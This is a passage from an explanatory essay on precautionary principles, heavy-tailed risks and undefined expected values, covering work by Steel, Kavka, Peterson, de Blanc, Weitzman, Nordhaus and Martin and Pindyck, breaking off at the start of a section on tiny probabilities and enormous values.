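- *Availability*. People worry about risks that come easily to mind. Plane crashes get far more attention than heat waves.
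- *Probability neglect*. People concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, some took precautions that involved extra driving and probably put them in greater danger.
- *System neglect*. People looking at a single problem find it hard to see what else a regulation will change.

This is a plausible account of how one-sided analyses arise without anyone intending to mislead, but it doesn't show which side people have overlooked in a particular dispute. Sunstein considers the reply that precaution might correct an existing bias, since officials neglect dangers that take decades to appear and many people are too optimistic about the risks they face. He grants that it sometimes does, but points out that environmental concerns can lie on both sides, as they do with nuclear power.

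According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Alan Randall accuses Sunstein of attacking a straw man by assuming that any risk at all triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. The first complaint is fair, since most versions apply only to severe dangers. The second seems mistaken, because the strong principle takes no account of the risks' relative size. It would rule out both acting and not acting even if one risk were a thousand times the other.

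### Asking for evidence

An obvious repair is to strengthen the knowledge condition. One version, from the philosopher Daniel Steel, applies only if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which an activity could lead to catastrophe. Under this version, governments should then phase out or significantly restrict the activity. Like Rendall's test, this condition excludes merely imagined dangers.

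Turner and Hartzell warn that a stricter knowledge condition can defeat the purpose of the precautionary principle. Its supporters want it for cases in which scientists are uncertain, such as the long-term effects of genetically modified crops. The more evidence is required before something counts as a threat, the fewer of these cases the principle covers. But if the condition is too lax, people will act when they know very little about how a harm would come about, and so very little about which precaution would prevent it.

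These drawbacks are real, but they don't rule out an intermediate standard. The early evidence that asbestos caused lung disease fell short of proof, but it was far better than the evidence that emissions cuts would lead to nuclear war. A condition that required credible evidence but not proof could have covered the danger from asbestos and excluded the nuclear war scenario.

Steel adds a *consistency* requirement, under which a version of the precautionary principle may not recommend a remedy that it would also forbid. Suppose a version prohibits any activity that might do economic or environmental harm. It prohibits high emissions, but it can't consistently recommend a carbon tax, because the tax would raise fuel prices and harm some businesses. Now suppose the damage condition is a catastrophe and the knowledge condition is a plausible mechanism. High emissions meet both conditions, but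 a moderate carbon tax presumably doesn't, so this version can recommend the tax.

The consistency requirement prevents people from accepting weak evidence about the danger while demanding strong evidence about the remedy. It also suggests a way to deal with Elster's case. His economic model predicts collapse if fossil fuel use falls drastically, which would rule out drastic cuts as a remedy, but governments could look for a slower reduction that might avoid both catastrophes.

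There may not always be an effective remedy that couldn't plausibly lead to catastrophe itself. If slow emissions cuts came too late, a government might consider solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. But if a war or pandemic then stopped the work, the suppressed warming could return quickly. When no safer remedy would be effective, Steel's requirement correctly stops the precautionary principle from recommending any of them, but it leaves open what to do instead.

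### Giving more weight to the worst case

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1984), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that people should give more heed to "the prophecy of doom" than to "the prophecy of bliss". Technology had made it possible to destroy humanity, and nobody could reliably predict technology's long-term effects. Jonas thought this uncertainty was itself a reason for caution.

Rendall defends the rule with an example about a doctor treating a patient's moderate acne. One drug will certainly relieve it. Another has a 90 per cent chance of curing it completely and a 10 per cent chance of killing the patient. The second drug is more likely to produce the best result, but the doctor should obviously prescribe the first. Someone can therefore act on a gloomy forecast without believing it will probably come true.

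This also answers part of an objection by John Harris and Søren Holm, who argue that systematically discounting the evidence on one side would distort people's beliefs and hold back science. The doctor can refuse to prescribe the second drug without distorting her beliefs, because she can still accept that it will probably work.

Turner and Hartzell object that Jonas never says *how much* more heed the prophecy of doom deserves. In the acne case, ordinary expected value answers this, because death is vastly worse than lingering spots. But Jonas's rule doesn't help if the first drug might also kill the patient. The doctor would then face two prophecies of doom and have to ask which was more likely. Jonas does distinguish well-grounded possibilities of disaster from "mere fearful fantasies". This distinction would exclude many invented dangers, but neither of the dangers in Elster's example.

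Stephen Gardiner's restricted principle is more precise. It uses *maximin*, a rule that selects the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. On its own, maximin is often too cautious. If one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, it selects the first, even if the 5 is very unlikely. Gardiner therefore applies the rule only when four conditions hold:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
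2. The people deciding care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable results.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner thinks buying insurance often meets these conditions, and that climate change does too. The fourth condition excludes Manson's bare possibilities. The second assumes that the cautious option guarantees an acceptable minimum, so the principle doesn't apply if that option might realistically end in catastrophe.

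Catriona McKinnon's case for climate precautions depends on this assumption. She compares two worst cases. In "Unnecessary Expenditure", governments take precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, wasting money they could have spent better. In "Methane Nightmare", they take no precautions and the planet becomes barely habitable. The first outcome is clearly better. But it is the worst result of precaution only if precautions could not realistically cause economic collapse or nuclear war. That is probably true of moderate measures, but it is a claim about economics and politics that McKinnon's comparison can't establish.

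Even when the remedy is only mildly harmful, cautious rules can disagree about whether to use it. Sven Ove Hansson describes a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm animals that drink the water. Scientists hold three opinions about what will happen. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the results are:

| | Only iron acetate can save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway |
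|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, because −12 is better than −17. Under a rival rule, *minimax regret*, we compare how much worse each choice could turn out than the alternative would have. Adding iron acetate could turn out at most 5 worse, and doing nothing at most 7 worse, so this rule recommends adding it. Hansson thinks maximin captures the idea of precaution better, while Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits people might miss. "Better safe than sorry" doesn't settle which rule to use, because we could be sorry about either a terrible outcome or a missed chance to do better.

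### Choosing the less likely disaster

During the Cold War, the philosopher Gregory Kavka asked in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* whether a superpower should keep a minimal nuclear deterrent or give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally. In his analysis, keeping the deterrent carries a smaller risk of the graver disaster, nuclear war, while giving it up carries a larger risk of a lesser disaster, domination by the rival superpower.

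Kavka found the usual rules hard to apply here. Expected value requires reliable figures, which nobody had. Maximin considers only the worst outcome of each option, so it favours disarmament even if war is very unlikely and domination almost certain. He instead proposed a *disaster avoidance principle*, under which one chooses the option less likely to bring about a disaster. He concluded that nuclear deterrence was permissible from a utilitarian point of view, which judges policies by their effects on everybody's welfare.

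Unlike the catastrophe principle, Kavka's rule can't forbid both options, because it compares them. It also requires very little information, since a government only has to judge which disaster is more likely, without estimating either probability.

The weakness of the rule is that it ignores the sizes of the disasters. Suppose deterrence has a 2 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, and disarmament a 10 per cent chance of leading to domination. The rule selects deterrence. If D is the badness of domination and W the badness of war, deterrence has the smaller expected harm only when

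0.02 × W < 0.10 × D,

which means that war must be less than five times as bad as domination. If it is a hundred times as bad, the expected harm of deterrence is twenty times that of disarmament, and the rule gives the wrong answer.

Kavka himself says that the fallout and dust from a retaliatory strike might destroy the human race. If so, and if future generations count, war could be thousands of times as bad as domination. Disaster avoidance is a sensible rule when the disasters are roughly similar in size. Otherwise, a government has to estimate how much worse one would be than the other.

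It can also be hard to tell which option makes disaster less likely. Kavka discusses a policy of retaliating only against military and economic targets far from cities. If this policy deterred the rival less than threatening its cities would, it would make war more likely and might put the rival's civilians in greater danger, even though it seems safer for them. The rival might also move its most valuable assets into cities. Kavka concludes that nobody really knows whether such milder threats deter as well as threats against cities.

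### Can a precautionary rule be coherent?

A rule that compares likelihoods avoids Manson's contradiction, but it may create others. Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that no precautionary principle can serve as a coherent rule for choosing between actions. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) explains the main version of his proof, which begins with a principle much like Kavka's. Suppose two acts each have a non-negligible chance of leading to a "fatal" outcome, meaning one past some threshold of badness, and the two outcomes are equally bad. Under this principle, if one act is *sufficiently* more likely to lead to its fatal outcome, people should prefer the other act.

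Peterson combined this principle with three other conditions:

- *Archimedes*: a change in the chances of better and worse non-fatal outcomes can be exactly offset by some non-negligible change in the chance of a fatal one.
- *Dominance*: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, people should not prefer the other.
- *Total order*: people can rank all acts, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.

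He proved that the four conditions are inconsistent, and concluded that the precautionary principle was the one to give up.

Boyer-Kassem objects that the proof assumes people can list every possible outcome, while many supporters of precaution care most about surprises. Few people foresaw, for example, that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer. He also rejects the Archimedean condition. He takes the point of precaution to be that no ordinary benefit can make up for a fatal outcome, so anyone who accepts the principle has already rejected the condition.

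The third objection is that Peterson's principle ranks acts only by the *most likely* way each could be fatal. Boyer-Kassem gives the example of a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant. In a version with invented figures, one repair method would kill the team if a particular fault is present, which has a 10 per cent chance. The other would kill the team if any of eight different faults is present, each with a 5 per cent chance. If only one fault can be present, the second method has a 40 per cent chance of killing the team. Peterson's principle still ranks it higher, because its most likely fatal fault has a 5 per cent chance rather than 10.

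Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, answers that a full precautionary principle must still give the right verdict in simple cases, where each act has only one possible fatal outcome. He proves that a problem remains even in these cases, without using Peterson's dominance condition. He also replaces exact offsetting with the weaker claim that better prospects in other respects can *at least* make up for some non-negligible increase in the chance of a catastrophe. Stefánsson observes that people seem to accept this claim about artificial intelligence research, because they support the research for the sake of safer roads and better medical diagnoses despite warnings of catastrophe.

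This example uses percentages, though the theorem requires only comparisons of likelihood. Suppose a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of a catastrophe is "sufficient" to trigger the precautionary principle. Policy A has a 1 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe. Policy B has a 1.4 per cent chance, but offers benefits large enough to make it at least as good as A. Policy C raises the chance to 1.8 per cent and policy D to 2.2 per cent, each with enough further benefits to make it at least as good as the policy before it. If rankings are consistent, D is at least as good as A. But D is 1.2 percentage points more likely than A to cause the catastrophe, so A is better under the principle.

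A defender could avoid this by replacing the required *difference* with a fixed *threshold*. Other things being equal, an act that keeps the chance of catastrophe at or below the threshold is then better than one that doesn't. Stefánsson shows that this version can rank options consistently but violates a principle he calls *Sub-alternative Dominance*. Under this principle, if one policy is at least as good as another in every separate part, and the parts don't affect each other, it is at least as good overall.

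Suppose the threshold is 1 per cent, and a regulator is considering ten useful chemicals, each with an independent 0.2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Each chemical is below the threshold, so the regulator may approve it for its benefits. Together, the ten have about a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, so under the same rule, approving none of them would have been better. To apply the rule safely, the regulator would have to consider every chemical that anyone might ever submit, all at once.

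Stefánsson's results are a serious problem for precautionary rules that allow trade-offs but treat catastrophes specially past some cut-off. Expected value avoids both defects because it has no cut-off, but for the same reason it gives a tiny chance of a vast catastrophe its full weight. Refusing all trade-offs would also avoid the problem, but Stefánsson finds that view too implausible to take seriously, and most defenders of precaution reject it too. Steel, who wants to keep the precautionary principle, takes the results to show which parts of standard decision theory its supporters must abandon.

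Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends Peterson's argument to people who can't rank every pair of outcomes or compare every pair of likelihoods. He drops both dominance and the complete ranking, which answers Boyer-Kassem's complaint that the proof depends on comparing all values with each other. His only assumption about trade-offs is that, in at least one case, someone may choose an act that is sufficiently more likely to cause a catastrophe. But the precautionary principle forbids that choice, so the contradiction is almost immediate. Stewart's result clarifies the disagreement but doesn't give a committed defender of precaution a new reason to accept the trade-off.

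Stewart suggests considering trade-offs first and precaution second. Where the evidence supports a range of probabilities, people would first keep every option that has the highest expected value under at least one probability in that range. They would then use a more cautious rule to choose among the remaining options.

The ban on a new technology shows how this could work. The ban is certain to cause 1,000 deaths, has a 1-in-a-million chance of preventing 10 billion, and has between a 0.5-in-a-million and a 2-in-a-million chance of causing 10 billion. Without the ban, the expected number of deaths is 10,000. With it, the number is between 6,000 and 21,000. Each option has fewer expected deaths under some of these probabilities, so both pass the first stage. If the second stage selects the option with the lower maximum expected deaths, it rejects the ban, because 10,000 is less than 21,000.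 If experts could show that the ban's chance of causing a catastrophe was at most 0.8 in a million, the ban would lead to at most 9,000 expected deaths and would be chosen at the first stage, without the cautious rule.

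## Heavy tails and expected values that are infinite or undefined

A government can compare expected deaths with and without a ban only if both totals are finite, and they may not be. Yudkowsky found that the sum did not converge when he let the stakes grow faster than their probabilities shrank. A distribution has a *heavy tail* when the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly compared with their size. Climate economists usually call this a fat tail.

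### Two coin games

In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The prize doubles with each toss while its probability halves, so each possible result adds exactly $1 to the expected value:

(1/2 × $2) + (1/4 × $4) + (1/8 × $8) + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The expected payout is infinite, so anyone who maximizes expected money should pay any finite price to play, although the chance of winning more than $1,000 is only 1 in 512.

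Small changes would make the total finite. If each doubling of the prize cut its probability to a third instead of a half, the game would be worth $4. If the casino could pay at most 2³⁰ dollars, about $1 billion, the game would be worth $31, and raising the limit to about $1 trillion would add only $10. The fact that money matters less to the rich doesn't solve the general problem, because the prize needn't be money. In Russell (2021), *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, the coin decides how many happy lives there will be.

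In 2004 Harris Nover and Alan Hájek added losses. In their Pasadena game, the player wins $2 if the first heads comes on the first toss, loses $2 if it comes on the second, wins about $2.67 on the third and loses $4 on the fourth. In general the amount is 2ⁿ/n dollars, which the player wins when n is odd and loses when n is even. Multiplying each amount by its probability gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

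Added in this order, the terms approach ln 2, so the game seems to be worth about 69 cents. But the probabilities and prizes stay the same if someone lists them in another order. Suppose five losses follow each gain:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/6 − 1/8 − 1/10 + 1/3 − 1/12 − …

Every term still appears exactly once, but the total is now about −0.11, and the player should pay to avoid the game.

*A Puzzle About Sums* explains how to reach any total by choosing the order in which gains and losses are added. The gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses. To reach 100, one adds gains until the total passes 100, then losses until it falls below 100, and repeats. The terms keep shrinking, so the total misses 100 by less and less.

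The Pasadena game therefore has no expected value, so we can't use expected value to compare playing it with not playing. If its expected value were zero, playing would be exactly as good as not playing.

Hájek and Nover argue in *Perplexing expectations* that the existing axioms of decision theory leave the game's value open, and that further axioms might settle it. *Putting Expectations in Order* (2007) argues instead that decision theory gives several conflicting answers, and that it is right to be sensitive to order. Coin tosses have a natural order, which favours the answer of 69 cents. But the same article describes an Alternating St Petersburg Game, in which even the natural order doesn't settle the value. With prizes of $2, −$4, $8, −$16 and so on, the terms are 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, so the running total switches between 1 and 0 for ever.

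The many-muggers reply has the same problem with the Boss's infinite series of rewards, which Hiller and Hasan matched one by one with rewards for refusing. Pairing the items as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … gives zero, but shifting the pairs by one place gives 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + …, which is 1. Possible muggers, unlike coin tosses, have no natural order, so no pairing is the correct one. Enormous stakes on both sides of a choice may then leave the expected value undefined instead of cancelling.

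Peterson (2013), in *A Generalization of the Pasadena Puzzle*, shows that the total value of an act can depend on the order in which its benefits and harms are added, even when its consequences are certain. For example, an act that will bring a benefit of 1, a harm of 1/2, a benefit of 1/3 and so on has no definite total. Many proposed solutions to the original puzzle don't cover this case.

### Repairs and their limits

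Kenny Easwaran proposed valuing the Pasadena game by what happens when someone plays it many times. The more often they play, the more likely it is that their average winnings are close to ln 2 dollars, or about 69 cents. He calls such a number a *weak expectation*. Someone who pays 60 cents a game will therefore very probably come out ahead in the long run. But in some games, such as the Alternating St Petersburg Game, the average never settles in this way. A mugging or the collapse of civilization also happens too rarely for anyone to rely on a long run.

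Another repair, Mark Colyvan's *relative expectation*, compares two games without valuing either one. The Altadena game pays $1 more than the Pasadena game whatever happens, so it is obviously better. Yet *Complex Expectations* (Hájek and Nover 2008) discusses a proof by Terrence Fine that any finite values for the two games are consistent with the standard axioms, so someone could prefer the Pasadena game without violating them. Relative expectation rules this out. It takes the difference between the two payoffs for each result of the tosses, then calculates the expected value of those differences. Here every difference is $1, so the Altadena game is better by $1.

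Colyvan's method depends on which payoffs occur together. Suppose lottery W is the St Petersburg game with prizes in happy lives, and a second lottery always pays one life fewer than W. The relative expectation then favors W by one life. Russell's lottery X uses an extra coin, paying one life if it lands heads and twice what W pays, minus one, if it lands tails. X has exactly the same chance of each prize as the second lottery, but its relative expectation with W doesn't exist, because the gains and the losses between them each have an infinite total.

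Russell ranks W above X by *stochastic dominance*. For any number of lives, W is at least as likely as X to yield that many or more, and for some numbers it is more likely. The principle is very plausible, but it has an odd consequence. Let Y be like X with the extra coin's heads and tails swapped. X and Y together always yield exactly as much as two copies of W, although each is worse than W on its own. For example, if the first toss lands heads, W yields 2 lives, while one of X and Y yields 1 and the other yields 3. Stochastic dominance also can't rank the Pasadena game against not playing, because the game may end in either a gain or a loss.

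### De Blanc's theorem

Nobody has to play these games. But Peter de Blanc proved that expected values can fail in the same way for an agent that takes every computable hypothesis seriously, as Yudkowsky's complexity-based probabilities require. In de Blanc (2007), *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, an agent chooses an input to an unknown environment, which returns a number. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and considers every computable rule that fits the results. The theorem needs two conditions:

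1. Every such rule has a probability above zero, and a computer could calculate a positive lower limit for it.
2. Utility has no limit, and its size is always at least that of some unlimited function that a computer could calculate.

The expected utility of any untried input is then undefined. If all possible programs are put in a list, B(n) is the largest number that any of the first n programs returns for that input. No computable function can stay above B, because it could be used to write a program that returned more than B(n) for its own position n in the list. The lower limits on the probabilities are computable, so the probabilities cannot keep shrinking as fast as B grows. De Blanc uses this to construct infinitely many hypotheses for which probability times utility is at least 1 in absolute value, so the sum that defines expected utility cannot converge.

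This is worse than the Pasadena game, whose terms shrink towards zero and so reach a total in some orders. De Blanc's terms have no total in any order because they don't shrink towards zero. This is true whether the vast utilities are good, bad or a mixture.

For a utility function that a computer can calculate, expected utilities converge only if utility is bounded. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends this result from single inputs to whole policies and lists several ways to avoid divergence. An agent could consider fewer hypotheses or have a utility function that no program can calculate, but he suggests that bounding utility may be simplest.

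Hanson's leverage penalty also avoids the theorem because it violates the first condition. The number of people at stake can grow as fast as B, and the penalty shrinks the probability to match, so the probability has no computable lower limit.

Even when every option has a finite expected value, there may be no best option. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a case in which AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, should act eventually but always does better by waiting one more step. Suppose acting at step n is worth 1 − 1/n and never acting is worth nothing. Every plan is worth less than 1, but acting at step n + 1 is always worth more than acting at step n. The paper excludes such cases by requiring utility to be continuous, which here would mean that never acting is worth nearly as much as acting after a very long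 wait.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman found the same race between probabilities and stakes in climate policy. In Weitzman (2009), *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, he looked at 22 studies of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. After allowing for further releases of greenhouse gases from thawing soils, he put the chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming at about 5 per cent, and of more than 20°C at about 1 per cent. He called these figures unbelievably crude. His *dismal theorem* doesn't depend on them. It has three main assumptions:

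1. An extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable without limit as consumption approaches zero. In his main example, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.
2. Nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes spread, so people have to estimate the spread from a limited amount of evidence.
3. Nothing known in advance limits how large the losses could be.

Let today's consumption be 1 and future consumption, after climate damage, be C = e⁻ʸ, so that y measures the loss on a logarithmic scale. The value of an extra unit is 1/C² = e²ʸ. If y follows a bell curve of known width, the probability of a large y falls faster than e²ʸ rises, so the expected value of the extra unit is finite.

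When people have to estimate the width, they should average over bell curves of many widths, including some very wide ones. The result is a heavy-tailed curve called Student's t. For large y it falls only about as fast as 1/yᵐ, where m increases with the amount of evidence. Suppose m is 10. Doubling y from 1 to 2 makes the loss about a thousand times less likely and an extra unit only seven times as valuable. Doubling y from 10 to 20 also makes the loss about a thousand times less likely, but it makes an extra unit 485 million times as valuable. More evidence raises m, so y must be larger before the value rises faster than the probability falls, but no finite amount of evidence prevents this from happening.

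The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is therefore infinite. The expected loss is also infinite, because utility in this example is −1/C, or −eʸ. Taken literally, this result implies that people today should give up almost anything to make people in the future slightly richer.

But at y = 10, consumption is 1/22,000 of today's, which nobody could live on. Weitzman therefore sets a floor D, below which a further fall makes no difference. He derives D from the *value of a statistical life*, which economists infer from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. A typical figure is about 100 times a person's annual consumption, which gives D = 0.01. If the end of civilization is ten times as bad, D is about 0.001.

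The floor makes the expected value finite, but the result depends on where the floor is set. An extra unit is worth 1/D², which is 10,000 at a floor of D = 0.01 and a million at D = 0.001. A one-in-10,000 chance of falling to the floor adds 1 to the expected value at the higher floor, as much as an extra unit is worth today, and 100 at the lower one. The lower floor is less likely to be reached, but under the theorem the total still grows without limit as the floor goes down. In the St Petersburg game, misjudging the casino's funds by a factor of a thousand might change the price by only $10. A similar error about the value of civilization could matter much more.

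Weitzman expected critics to say that infinities have no place in economics. He replied that anyone can remove the infinity with an arbitrary limit, but the result is then a large number that depends on the limit. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to these basic ideas than to the technicalities. That emphasis seems right, because the dependence on the limit is a problem even for someone who thinks an infinite loss makes no sense.

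### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, another leading climate economist, accepts that extreme outcomes can matter a great deal but doubts that they invalidate ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, uses building codes to distinguish two kinds of tail dominance. Suppose planners who prepare for the worst earthquake in a century keep buildings 100 metres from a fault. As they consider rarer earthquakes, the best distance might rise to 150 metres and then stop rising, which is *weak tail dominance*. If it keeps rising, to 200 metres, 400, 1,000 and so on, there is no best distance. This is *strong tail dominance*, which the dismal theorem requires.

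Climate change could easily be an example of the weak kind. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, estimates that at least half of the expected welfare loss comes from outcomes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) would call "extremely unlikely", meaning a chance of 5 per cent or less. Most risks that people insure against are also in this range.

Nordhaus attacks each of Weitzman's assumptions. He argues that if consumption near zero is infinitely bad, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth is 1 in 10^1,000,000, which no society would do. He is surely right about that, but Weitzman's floor on consumption already removes this implication.

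Nordhaus also looks for the heavy tail in economic data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He finds that output per person fell by at least 15 per cent in 11 per cent of ten-year periods, and by more than half in about 1 per cent. In his simplified model the tail applies to consumption itself instead of its logarithm, so the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite only if people are sufficiently averse to risk. He calculates that, with the tail he finds, their risk aversion would have to be at least 4 on the usual scale, compared with 2 in Weitzman's example. He considers 4 higher than economists normally observe, but Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, put the usual range at 2 to 5 or even higher. The historical comparison is also imperfect, because a country in crisis can import food and receive aid, which would not be possible if every country collapsed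 at once.

Nordhaus's other evidence comes from an Antarctic ice core covering 400,000 years. Temperature and carbon dioxide rose and fell together, partly because warming released more carbon dioxide. The correlation therefore exaggerates how much warming carbon dioxide causes, so Nordhaus uses it to set an upper limit of about 12°C per doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman had considered a limit of this kind and answered that nobody knows how much damage such temperatures would do. The losses then remain very uncertain, but the argument depends on economics instead of climate physics, and there is even less evidence about the economics.

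The theorem also does not model policies. An infinite expected loss from warming is a reason to cut emissions only if the cuts would reduce that loss. Nordhaus observes that if no policy could prevent the worst asteroid impacts, they would be irrelevant to the choice of policy. An analysis that counts only the catastrophic risks of warming is also one-sided. If drastic emissions cuts had their own heavy-tailed risk of economic collapse, cutting and not cutting would both have an infinite expected loss, and the theorem would give no reason to prefer either.

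Nordhaus's broadest objection is that the reasoning applies to many other threats, including asteroids, "robotic enslavement", earthquakes and financial meltdowns. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* quotes his argument that biology and technology have fewer well-understood constants than geophysics, so uncertainty about them is greater. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he warned that people who accepted the theorem would probably "drown in a sea of anxiety". If every one of these threats has an infinite expected loss, society should give up almost everything to prevent each of them and has no way to decide which comes first. This is a decisive objection to using the infinite result as a guide to policy, though it doesn't show that any of the threats is small.

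The Reason article adds that people would notice rapid warming and cut emissions in time. Weitzman had warned that the long delay between emissions and warming might severely limit this option.

Dethier, in *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, argues that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities to count. Neither claims to know the probability of a collapse, but Nordhaus leaves collapse out of the calculation for that reason, while Weitzman thinks the same ignorance is a reason to include it. Dethier also reports that by 2021 the IPCC considered more than 5°C of warming per doubling of CO₂ very unlikely, though it was less confident about this upper limit than about the lower one. Better evidence has therefore made the temperatures Weitzman considered look less likely, but it hasn't settled what to do about the remaining uncertainty.

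### Finite stakes

Rendall defends Weitzman by treating the devastation of the planet as an enormous but finite loss. If the United States decided to burn as much fossil fuel as possible, it might cause runaway warming, but it might also provoke voters into electing the country's first Green government. If the stakes were infinite, remote possibilities like this would leave no way to choose between burning the fuel and cutting emissions, as in Pascal's wager. With finite stakes, probabilities still matter, and Rendall thinks high emissions are much more likely than cuts to impoverish humanity permanently.

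This answers the objection that the theorem gives no guidance, and it makes the position of the floor less important. The case for cuts, like the case for banning a new technology, depends on the difference between the probabilities of collapse with and without them. If cuts make a collapse less likely, a larger loss can only strengthen the case for them, so people who disagree about the size of the loss can still agree on the direction of policy. They will disagree about how much to spend. If cuts lower the probability by one in a thousand, they are worth a tenth of a year's consumption when the loss from a collapse would be 100 years' consumption, and a whole year's when it would be 1,000.

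Rendall also develops an example of Weitzman's about conflicting experts. One adviser says that a house has a 1-in-10,000 chance of burning down this year, and another says 1 in 1,000. An insurance policy costs $200 and would be worth $500,000 after a fire. Its expected benefit is $50 if the first adviser is right and $500 if the second is. Someone who gives the first adviser a 60 per cent chance of being right should still buy the policy, because its overall expected benefit is (0.6 × $50) + (0.4 × $500) = $230, which is more than it costs. The more alarming forecast can therefore justify buying insurance even when it is the less credible one.

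Neither argument tells a government how to divide its money among several dangers, which was the practical side of Nordhaus's worry.

### Several catastrophes at once

Martin and Pindyck study this problem with finite losses and known probabilities. They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by society's *willingness to pay*, the largest share of consumption it would permanently give up to eliminate the danger.

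In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at some future date unless averted, and each would halve consumption. Risk aversion is 2, as in Weitzman's example. If there were only one catastrophe, society would give up 33 per cent of its consumption to avert it. If the other were also coming, society would give up 40 per cent to avert the first, because the future would be poorer and each remaining unit of consumption more valuable. But it would give up only 60 per cent to avert both, rather than twice 40 per cent, because giving up the first 40 per cent makes any further sacrifice more painful.

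Suppose averting each catastrophe costs 35 per cent. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, since its benefit of 40 per cent exceeds its cost. But society should avert exactly one, because total utility is −4.62 if it averts one, −4.73 if it averts both and −5 if it averts neither.

Their general rule converts these percentages into changes in utility. With risk aversion of 2, a willingness to pay of w becomes a benefit B = 1/(1 − w) − 1, and a cost of t becomes K = 1/(1 − t) − 1. Society should choose the set of catastrophes with the highest score, where

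score = (1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s).

Martin and Pindyck summarize this as "benefits add, costs multiply". Suppose averting a large catastrophe costs a third of consumption and is worth half of it, so that K = 0.5 and B = 1. Two smaller ones each cost a fifth and are worth three-eighths, so that K = 0.25 and B = 0.6. The scores are:

| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
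| None | 1.00 |
| One small | 1.28 |
| The large one | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| The large one and one small | 1.39 |
| Both small ones | 1.41 |

The best policy is to avert the two small catastrophes and accept the risk of the large one. A government that started with the most valuable single project would miss this policy. It would choose to avert the large catastrophe, then one small one, and then stop, because also averting the other would lower the score.

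Each catastrophe that society averts raises the standard for the next. Another project is worth adding only if its B/K is greater than 1 plus the Bs of the projects already chosen. Many small dangers can therefore crowd out a large one, or one another. Suppose there are many catastrophes, and averting each one costs 1.5 per cent of consumption and is worth 2 per cent. Society should then avert 17 of them when risk aversion is 2, but only 6 when it is 4. The ordinary cost-benefit test works for projects that are tiny even when taken together, because they don't affect one another in this way.

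Given Nordhaus's long list of threats, it is a mistake to assess climate change, or any other catastrophe of that size, on its own. Rational choice is still possible, provided the losses are finite and somebody can estimate the probabilities.

Martin and Pindyck took their subtitle from Scylla and Charybdis, the two sea monsters in the *Odyssey*, one of which Odysseus could avoid only by sailing close to the other. In the examples above, the catastrophes are connected only through the budget, but the formula can also include a remedy that creates a danger of its own. Suppose averting the large catastrophe introduces a new one, and eliminating the new one would have a benefit of B′ on the same scale. If society is considering no other project, the score falls from 2/1.5 to (2 − B′)/1.5. The remedy is then worthwhile only if B′ is less than 0.5, so the new danger must be less than half as serious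 as the one removed.

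## The choice between recklessness, timidity and intransitivity

Martin and Pindyck's method gives every catastrophe some weight, however improbable. Many people would rather never give up something good for a tiny chance of something enormous. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that this policy is much harder to maintain than it sounds.

### The devil's trades

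They imagine someone on their deathbed, with no afterlife. God gives this person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. The person accepts, and the devil offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by 0.1 per cent.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
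|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 1 in 2 |
| 6,904 | 10^6,904 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

After an hour the person has made 50,000 trades, and they die that night.

No single trade looks foolish, but a person who makes all of them gives up a certain year of life for almost certain death. The person could stop after, say, 20 trades, with a 98 per cent chance of 10²⁰ years. But they would then be refusing ten times as many years to avoid a 0.1 per cent cut in their chances, and it is hard to see why that trade is worse than the one before.

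### Why one of three things must be true

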